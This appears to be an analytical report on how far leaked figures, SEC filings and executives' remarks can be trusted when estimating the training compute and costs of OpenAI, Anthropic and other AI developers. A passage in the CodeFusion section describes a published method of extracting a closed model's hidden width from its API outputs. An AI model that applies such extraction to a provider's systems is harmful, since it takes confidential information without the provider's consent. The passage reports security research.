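The middle values add up to about $445 million, or 9% of the R&D total. Even if every model cost the top of its range, the sum would be $1.5 billion, or 30%. The rest of the R&D money paid for experiments, failed attempts and models that OpenAI didn't release. An outsider who took the leaked $3 billion for "training" to mean final runs would therefore have overestimated their cost by a factor of about seven.

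GPT-4.5 accounts for almost nine-tenths of the $445 million, so the accuracy of the 9% depends mostly on the estimate for that one model. The leak can't improve that estimate, because a $5 billion budget could cover GPT-4.5 at either end of Epoch AI's range, and nothing in the three leaked figures makes either end more likely.

### What leaked about Anthropic

The Information reported Anthropic's "optimistic" projections for 2025 in December of that year, when most of the money had already gone out. Epoch AI used them to reconstruct the company's expenses:

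1. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, so its total expenses were about $9.7 billion.
2. It spent $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch AI took this to mean all R&D computing, including experiments.
3. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 40%. The other 60% of revenue is $2.7 billion, which Epoch AI counted as inference.
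4. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and everything else.

That makes $6.8 billion for computing. Epoch AI called the result somewhat speculative, because a second-hand report seldom explains the accounting behind a number.

Step 3 is the weakest because the cost of serving customers can include costs other than computing, such as commissions to the cloud companies that resell the models. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes another report by The Information, which said Anthropic had told some investors that it paid Amazon a much higher share of such sales than the 20% of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft. If Anthropic counted those payments as a cost of serving customers, its inference bill was below $2.7 billion.

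An earlier set of projections had also leaked. Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* reported that computing made up the vast majority of Anthropic's and OpenAI's costs. Aigazine's *Anthropic projects lower infrastructure costs than OpenAI's*, which seems to summarise the same projections, puts Anthropic's server spending at about 600% of revenue in 2024 and about 140% in 2025. Aigazine is a minor site and a poor authority on its own, but its percentages can now be compared with the filed accounts.

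### What Anthropic filed

American companies register a share sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a form called an S-1. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and that the SEC has not judged its accuracy. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three weeks later with a price range for the shares, carries the same warnings.

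The filed figures are still more trustworthy than a leak, partly because an outside auditor must check the full-year accounts, though not the part-year ones.

Reuters saw a confidential draft a month before the public filing. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relayed the draft's figures for 2025: operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for "compute and infrastructure", three times as much as in 2024. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, gives the same numbers but also took them from Reuters, so it does not independently confirm them.

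The public filing provides a better check on the $7.33 billion because it breaks down part of the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm, adds the first nine months of each year from an amended version of the filing. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2026, and Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* goes back to 2023. The missing quarters can be calculated by subtracting these figures from one another.

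| Period | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|
| All of 2023 | $0.433 billion |
| All of 2024 | About $2.4 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $2.334 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.05 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.95 billion, if the year's total was $7.33 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $3.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.863 billion |

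The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 falls between those for the quarters before and after it. If the draft's total had been wrong by a billion dollars, the fourth-quarter figure would have looked out of line with the other two.

However, an outsider has to choose the right line of the accounts. Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was about $42 billion, but some $34 billion of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of financing that could later convert into shares, not money the company spent. Its operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $8.06 billion.

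### How far off were the leaks?

Revenue grew about twelvefold to $4.585 billion in 2025, so it was roughly $380 million in 2024. A computing bill of $2.4 billion is about 640% of that revenue, compared with the leaked figure of 600%. Both growth factors are rounded, so the true percentage could be somewhat higher or lower.

| Anthropic's figure | Leaked | Filed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.585 billion | 1.02 |
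| Computing, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 1.08 |
| Computing as a share of revenue, 2024 | About 600% | About 640% | 1.07 |
| Computing as a share of revenue, 2025 | About 140% | 160% | 1.14 |
| Total expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 1.30 |
| Loss, 2025 | $5.2 billion | $8.06 billion | 1.55 |

The leaked computing figures were far more accurate than any outside estimate of a training run could be expected to be. The larger errors in expenses and losses probably come from differences in definition. The leaked loss was EBITDA, which excludes interest, taxes and depreciation, and companies often exclude stock-based pay as well. The filed operating loss includes depreciation and stock-based pay, but not interest or income taxes. Computing accounted for only about $0.5 billion of the $2.95 billion difference in total expenses.

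Differences in definitions could also have made the computing figures look closer than they were, because two possible differences would partly cancel out. "Compute and infrastructure" may cover items that Epoch AI put under "everything else", and the $2.7 billion for inference may include commissions that Anthropic reports on another line.

All six leaked figures were lower than the filed ones. Anthropic spent more in the last three months of 2025 than in the first six, so any projection that underestimated the growth late in the year would have come out low. The word "optimistic" in The Information's report also suggests that Anthropic was showing the smaller of its expected losses.

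For OpenAI, the closest thing to an official figure comes from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that he testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. That implies about $16.7 billion for 2025, or between $14 billion and $20 billion if "triple" was approximate. During 2025, Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* had projected that OpenAI's cloud computing bill for the year would exceed $15 billion. The projection was about right, though a much larger bill would also have fit it.

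Brockman's testimony gives the 2024 leak some support too. Epoch AI's version of that leak adds up to $6.8 billion, including inference. The $16.7 billion figure for 2025 is 2.5 times as much, and You finds that OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. If the 2024 figure were wrong by a factor of two, growth in 2025 would look either very slow or very fast.

None of this applies to future commitments. Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing were at least $518 billion in the draft that Reuters saw, and Forlini found $542 billion to $567 billion in the October filing. Sacra puts purchase commitments and leases together at $895 billion as of the first amendment, on 2 November. The company kept signing deals, and most of the money is not due for years.

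Suppliers' accounts can confirm only some deals. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traced one multi-year agreement, reported at $6.8 billion, to a press release by the cloud company CoreWeave but did not find it in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

### A limit on any single run

A developer can't spend more on one training run than it spends on all its computing. Converting that total spending to FLOP, in the same way as a stated training cost, therefore gives an upper limit on the run's compute.

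Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in 2024. At $2 per GPU-hour and Meta's training speed per GPU, that would buy 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, about 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this upper limit is too high to test the estimate. Amodei put the model's cost at a "few $10M's", which is only 1 to 3% of the year's spending if it means $20 million to $80 million.

A shorter period gives a more useful limit. Amodei's dates put the training between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic hasn't published its spending for those months, but if it grew steadily between the 2023 and 2024 totals, it was about $300 million. That would buy 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, six times Epoch AI's estimate.

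At this level the accounts start to rule out some estimates. A run at the top of Epoch AI's error range for the model, 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, would cost about $250 million, more than four-fifths of what Anthropic spent on computing in those three months. The company was also serving customers and running experiments, so a run of that size is very unlikely. Amodei's remark supported the same conclusion, but this argument doesn't depend on his wording or motives. Its weak point is the assumption of steady growth, since a large new contract early in the year would raise the limit.

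The limit has since become much looser. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's $9.863 billion could have bought 7 × 10^27 FLOP at the same price and speed. That is 14 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run on its list.

Training runs are easier to estimate for smaller companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, the Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong, had to report their spending on R&D computing separately from the cost of serving users. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D computing in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half of the year. On the same assumptions, those sums would buy 1.0 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Either company would have had to give up nearly all its experiments to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. The same can't be said of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose budgets are dozens of times larger.

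The method can set the limit too low if a company gets computing at a steep discount, as Anthropic might from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all invest in it.

### Checking the number of chips

A computing bill can also test an estimate of how many chips a company uses. Epoch AI estimates, partly from an internal OpenAI memo, that Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.19 million H100s. Dividing the fourth-quarter bill of $2.95 billion across that many chips gives $1.12 per H100-equivalent per hour. If the fleet averaged only a million H100-equivalents over the quarter, the price was about $1.34.

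The same calculation for OpenAI gives about $2.10. It uses Brockman's implied $16.7 billion for 2025 and an average fleet of 0.9 million, the midpoint of the steep increase that Epoch AI estimates for the year.

So either Anthropic was paying much less than OpenAI for the same computing power, or it had fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks. The first is quite possible. Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips, which can cost less than Nvidia's, and prices per unit of computing were falling during the year, so a fourth-quarter price looks low beside a full-year one. But OpenAI's memo described a competitor, and an overestimate of Anthropic's chips would also make its price look low. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 0.84 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic's price rises to about $1.60.

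### Why a total can't be divided among models

Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" line combines training, experiments and serving customers. The leak for 2025 gives a separate figure for training, $4.1 billion out of $6.8 billion. To estimate the cost of a single model's final run, an outsider still needs to know what share of the training money went to final runs and how that share was divided among models.

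Morrison and colleagues cited an analysis of three AI companies in which final runs took 10 to 23% of research computing. If Anthropic was similar, it spent $410 million to $940 million on final runs in 2025. At $2 an hour and Meta's speed, that comes to 3.0 to 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP for all its models together. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 alone, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, fits easily within that total. The total could also consist of one run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and some small ones, or of six equal runs.

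Dollars are becoming harder to convert into amounts of computing. According to Forlini, Anthropic has built software that distributes its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and each type delivers a different number of operations per dollar. The price of the same chip can also change quickly. Sacra notes that Anthropic blamed a weaker margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost more than its usual supply. If all of that spending fell within the quarter, it made up half the quarter's computing bill, and an outsider using the normal price would overestimate how much computing the company got.

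Anthropic is also starting to lease chips and data centre space directly, under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Accountants treat part of the payments on some long leases as loan interest, so some of the cost could move out of the computing line.

### Anthropic's own account of where its computing goes

In September 2026 Anthropic published some information about the split. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how they allocate their computing.

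For the third measure, Anthropic examined the week of 13 to 20 July and estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D computing and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports the company's caution that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a leading model. The 6% is therefore a poor guide to how much effort goes into safety.

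Anthropic's bill for the third quarter averaged about $750 million a week. If 60% of that was R&D, as in the leak for 2025, these shares came to about $27 million of computing a week for safety work and $54 million for AI-driven research. Each weekly sum would be roughly what Anthropic had spent on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier, which was "a few $10M's".

Neither percentage gives the size of a training run. The share used by the largest run in progress would be far more useful, because an outsider could combine it with the quarterly bill and the run's length to estimate the run's cost. One week is also a short sample, because a final run can occupy a large part of a company's chips for months, and all the shares could look quite different in a week when one had just started or finished.

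Anthropic calculated the July figures itself. It plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They are supposed to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like these. If their access extends to training logs, they could check a run's compute without the conversions that a financial filing requires.

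## When have leaked and insider figures been wrong?

Most figures that turned out to be wrong or baseless came from people who seemed close to a training run but had no access to it. A chip supplier's chief executive started the claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, and Microsoft researchers who published a size for ChatGPT took it from a magazine article. Figures from internal documents have a better record, but outsiders have seldom been able to check those about a single model.

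Most of the disputed figures are parameter counts, and an error in the active parameters carries straight through to the compute estimate.

### GPT-4's 100 trillion parameters

In August 2021, before OpenAI had trained GPT-4, Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras, said, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters" (Wired, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, 2021). He added that it wouldn't be ready for several years.

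Feldman's company, Cerebras, was launching a cluster of chips that could run a model of 120 trillion parameters. The largest models then had about a trillion, and he admitted to Wired that nobody had a model that large. VentureBeat (2021) quotes his claim that Cerebras was extending the trillion-parameter boundary "by two orders of magnitude". A GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters would have been an ideal use for the cluster. Cerebras had talked to OpenAI's engineers, and Sam Altman had invested in the company. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 a year later, so at best Feldman was passing on an early plan.

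The Algorithmic Bridge's writer, who had helped to spread the number, later compared his article with Feldman's words and found that he had dropped the "about" and changed "several years" to "a few years". These changes made a guess about something years away look like a specification.

By January 2023, a viral tweet was comparing GPT-4's supposed 100 trillion parameters with GPT-3's 175 billion. According to Futurism, Altman called the claim "complete bullshit" in an interview with StrictlyVC and said he didn't know where the rumours came from. The Wired article that started this rumour also quotes Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the chart that went with the claim.

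Outsiders had good reason to doubt the figure of 100 trillion parameters without relying on Altman. Training a dense model of that size on only as much text as GPT-3, about 300 billion tokens, would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The cluster described in the GPT-4 leak would have needed more than two years to do this, and the model would still have been badly undertrained. A mixture of experts could have had far fewer active parameters, but that wasn't part of the rumour.

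Altman's denial slightly strengthens the later figure of 1.8 trillion, which OpenAI has not denied, because it shows that he would sometimes reject a number that was badly wrong. But he had a special reason to reject the earlier number, which was raising hopes that GPT-4 couldn't meet.

### CodeFusion's 20 billion

*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 26 October 2023) presented a small Microsoft model that writes computer code and compared it with larger models. One of these was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The paper listed it as having 20 billion parameters, though OpenAI had never published its size.

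Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and ran its models, so many readers assumed that the researchers knew the number. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* called it a "leak" and explained it by saying that OpenAI had presumably compressed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to about a ninth of its size. The article has no correction.

Singh and colleagues withdrew the paper four days after posting it. In their notice, they called the number "inappropriately sourced conjecture". They had no direct knowledge of the model's size and had taken the number from a single article without citing it. In *Clearing up confusion*, the blogger SomeOddCodeGuy followed the link in the notice to a February 2023 Forbes article, which gave ChatGPT's size in passing as 20 billion parameters. The article appeared before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the number may not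 have referred to the same model. The error had little to do with the research, and Singh and colleagues presented the paper at a leading language-processing conference that December.

The withdrawal shows that the 20 billion had no good source, but not that it was wrong. Academics soon found a way to test it. A language model's last step turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

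scores = W × h

Here h is the internal list, whose length is called the model's width, and W is a fixed table with a row for each token. OpenAI's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, but if the width is 4,096, the scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An outsider can therefore find the width by counting how many outputs they collect before each new one is a combination of earlier ones.

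Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, first tested their method of estimating a model's width from its outputs on small open models, and got the exact widths. They then applied it to nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the estimate levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They judged the true width to be 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two and faulty outputs can only push the estimate up. Known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably has a similar number of active parameters.

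A standard dense model has about 12 × width² parameters per layer, or 200 million at a width of 4,096. At that width, 7 billion parameters would take about 35 layers, which is normal, but 20 billion would take about 100, which would make the model unusually deep and narrow. The measurement makes a dense model of 20 billion parameters unlikely, but as Finlayson and colleagues recognised, it doesn't rule out a mixture of experts with 20 billion in total. They tested the version OpenAI was offering in February 2024, and the company could have changed the model since the Forbes article.

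In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues independently measured the same width at about the same time. OpenAI confirmed their result but asked them not to publish it, so outsiders can't compare it with the 4,096. Their method is accurate, since it gave the width of five out of six open models to within one. After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the method, both companies changed their services to block such measurements or make them more expensive, which restricted one of the few checks on a closed model's size that required no inside source.

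### Estimates that readers took for a leak

A year later, another paper with Microsoft authors caused the same confusion, although this time the authors had been careful. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models find mistakes in medical notes, and listed approximate model sizes for context. The revised version of January 2025 describes these estimates as "mined from public articles only" and says the authors cannot vouch for them.

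A footnote names the websites they used, including Thompson's site, whose GPT-4 page reproduces Yam Peleg's thread, and The Algorithmic Bridge.

| Model | Size in MEDEC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 1.76 trillion | Exactly George Hotz's total from June 2023 |
| ChatGPT | about 175 billion | 20 billion in CodeFusion; about 7 billion active, from its width |
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion | About 200 billion, estimated by Epoch AI |
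| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 175 billion | About 400 billion, estimated by Epoch AI |

The two sizes in the ChatGPT row differ by a factor of almost nine, though both come from teams with Microsoft authors. That gap should have made readers doubt that Microsoft's researchers had inside knowledge. One of the figures, 175 billion parameters, is just GPT-3's published size.

In April 2025, Tim Kellogg nevertheless presented the list in *Bluesky Thread* as the "previously unknown model sizes" of popular closed models. He mentioned that it came from a medical paper by Microsoft but left out the paper's warning. A reader would have mistaken Hotz's podcast remark, by then nearly two years old, for a disclosure by OpenAI's largest partner.

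The Epoch AI estimates in the table come from Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. His estimate for GPT-4o agrees with the list, but that doesn't confirm the number, since the websites could have copied his estimate or one like it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two sizes differ by a factor of 2.3. Calculating the model's training compute from either size would also require the number of tokens it was trained on.

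In 2026 a paper circulated on Twitter that estimated the sizes of closed models by probing what they knew. It put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion. A LessWrong post, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, questioned the quality of the probes and how the paper scored them. One reader objected to the post's scoring change because it made the method worse at predicting the sizes of known models. The 9.7 trillion figure is an outside estimate from a disputed method, though its two digits make it look like it was copied from a document.

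### Did a larger Claude help to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

In December 2024 SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and had decided not to release it. According to the newsletter, Anthropic instead used the model to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge answers during Sonnet's later training. About seven weeks later, in his essay on DeepSeek, Dario Amodei denied that Sonnet's training had involved a larger or more expensive model in any way.

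The two statements conflict on an ordinary reading, but both could be true if they refer to different versions of Sonnet, the original from June 2024 and the improved one from October. SemiAnalysis was explaining how the larger model had made Sonnet better, which fits the October version. Amodei dated the training to early 2024, which fits the June version. But he didn't distinguish between the two, and most customers were using the newer version by the time he wrote.

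Amodei is a much better source than SemiAnalysis on the June version, because he ran the company and signed his statement, while SemiAnalysis named no sources. The October version is harder to judge, because a hidden larger model would have undermined his argument that Sonnet was fairly cheap, which gave him a reason to give his statement a narrow meaning.

The disagreement doesn't affect the compute of Sonnet's final run, which wouldn't include the larger model's training either way. But if SemiAnalysis was right, Epoch AI's estimate from test scores is more likely to be too high.

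A very similar story appeared in August 2026, when Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes how AI news accounts spread the idea as a rumour, with siren emojis. Anthropic does not seem to have confirmed or denied it. Patel may well have had sources, but a theory is a weaker claim than the 2024 report, and most people who saw it online would not have known it was only a theory.

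### Two leaks of documents

Leaked documents have done better. In May 2023, CNBC reported from internal Google documents that PaLM 2, then Google's newest language model, had 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. Google had chosen not to publish the model's size. The two numbers give:

6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion = 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Google's paper on PaLM 2 allows a partial check of the leaked figures, because it describes the largest version as significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model, its predecessor, but trained with more compute. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The leaked figures imply a model 37% smaller, trained with 2.9 times as much compute, so they fit both statements. Many other combinations would also fit, e.g. 250 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens.

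Google does not seem to have disputed the numbers, but as with GPT-4, that is weak evidence that they are right. A more serious doubt is which version of PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters, since Google offered several sizes. The figure makes most sense for the largest, and an outsider who applied it to a smaller version would overestimate that version's compute.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left a draft blog post about a new model, Claude Mythos, in a publicly searchable data store. After reporters from Fortune (2026) reviewed the material, the company confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers. A spokesperson called the model "the most capable we've built to date".

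That confirmation covered the model's existence and abilities, but not its size. Websites soon supplied a size themselves. gentic.news published an AI-generated article, based on a single YouTube video, which claimed the leaked documents had revealed 10 trillion parameters. AInauten examined a similar claim from the website Geeky Gadgets and found no Anthropic announcement or technical paper to support it. A genuine leak can make a false number more convincing, because readers who check will find that the leak happened.

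In August, an anonymous X account attached the same number to a different company, claiming that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 10 trillion parameters and would come out that month. Wallstreetcn's Chinese article *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* first discussed what would follow if the number was true, but a few paragraphs later it treated the number as fact and described the growth since GPT-4 with amazement. The release date was easier to check and seems to have been slightly wrong, since news of the launch is from early September.

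### Recent remarks by suppliers and rivals

When OpenAI unveiled Astra, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs and that 400,000 more were coming.

The figure of 100,000 GPUs is believable because Nvidia presumably knows how many chips it delivered. But TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out in its headline that Huang has a product to sell. The remark also doesn't include how long the GPUs ran. Each has a 16-bit peak of about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them would perform 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in one month at 30% utilization, or 1.9 × 10^27 in six months at 50%. OpenAI has not published a total that could narrow this range.

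Elon Musk's remarks about Anthropic are harder to classify, because he both competes with the company and rents data centres to it. When SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, he called it "an Opus-class model", meaning comparable to Anthropic's large Claude Opus models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He could have meant its test scores, its size or its training compute. If he meant compute and was thinking of Claude Opus 4, Grok 4.5 would have used less compute than Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 did. He most likely meant its abilities, so the remark doesn't help estimate its training compute.

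The next day Musk conceded that Anthropic was ahead. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes his prediction that the company would "undoubtedly have Mythos 2 ready soon". Praise from a rival is usually more credible than praise from a friend, but Musk also rents chips to Anthropic and benefits when investors think well of it. The word "undoubtedly" suggests that he was guessing. As the owner of the data center, he knows how many chips Anthropic rents from him, but that doesn't tell him which model it is training.

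The head of a leading developer can be wrong about a competitor. Amodei made a mistaken claim about DeepSeek's chips, repeating what he had read as an outsider would, and later corrected it.

### Five questions to ask of a figure

1. How close was the source to the run? Feldman sold chips, and the CodeFusion researchers worked for OpenAI's largest investor, but neither had seen the training records. The useful question is whether this person, in this job, would have handled the number. A chip supplier would know about deliveries, and a finance director about bills. Few people outside the training team would know the number of tokens.
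2. What did the source gain from it? A motive doesn't make a number false, but it shows which way the number probably leans. Feldman and Huang gain from large numbers, while Amodei, writing about DeepSeek, gained from a small one. An outsider can then treat the figure as an upper or lower limit. If Amodei wanted Sonnet to look cheap, it probably didn't cost less than he implied.
3. Does the figure say what it counts? A parameter count may be total or active, and a cost may or may not include experiments. A model's name can also cover several versions, as it did for PaLM 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the quantity is unclear, an honest and well-informed source can still mislead.
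4. Could the source get into legal trouble for a false statement? Investors can sue over a misleading document in a share sale, and a witness can face prosecution for lying under oath. SpaceX's filing, for example, gave far less power for Colossus 2 than Musk had announced. The law discourages false numbers more than missing ones, however, and a company can avoid the risk by giving no number at all.
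5. Is a second source independent? Unusual digits often reveal a copy. The 1.76 trillion in MEDEC is Hotz's total, not the rounder 1.8 trillion that other accounts give. The best second source uses a different kind of evidence, such as a satellite image of a site that the owner has described, or a measured width for a model whose size someone has leaked.

The five kinds of inside figure do well on different questions:

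| Kind of figure | Closeness to the run | Likely bias | Clear about what it counts? | Legal risk | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous leak | Usually unknown; better if from a document | Hard to judge | Often, e.g. parameters and tokens | Low | Rare; most later reports repeat it |
| Named executive's remark | High for the company's own models, low for a rival's | Often strong and easy to identify | Seldom | Low, except under oath or when investors rely on it | Rare |
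| Reported cluster size | High for the hardware, low for the run | Upwards, if the owner announces it | Partly; chips and power are easy to confuse | Low until the company files it | Satellite images and power supply |
| Leaked accounts | High for spending, low for any one run | Towards smaller losses | Partly; definitions vary | Some, if the company gave them to investors | Later filings |
| Official filing | High for spending, low for any one run | Limited by auditors and lawyers | Yes, for a whole company | High | Audits and suppliers' accounts |

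Anonymous leaks, such as the one about GPT-4, give the most useful figures but have the weakest support. Filings are the best supported, but they don't give training compute for individual models.

Executives' remarks vary the most in reliability. When executives talk about their own company's model, the number is probably true in some sense, but it is hard to tell in which sense. Altman's "more than" $100 million is an example. A remark about a rival's model deserves little more weight than a good outside estimate. If the speaker supplied something to the rival, the remark deserves more weight, but only on what was supplied.
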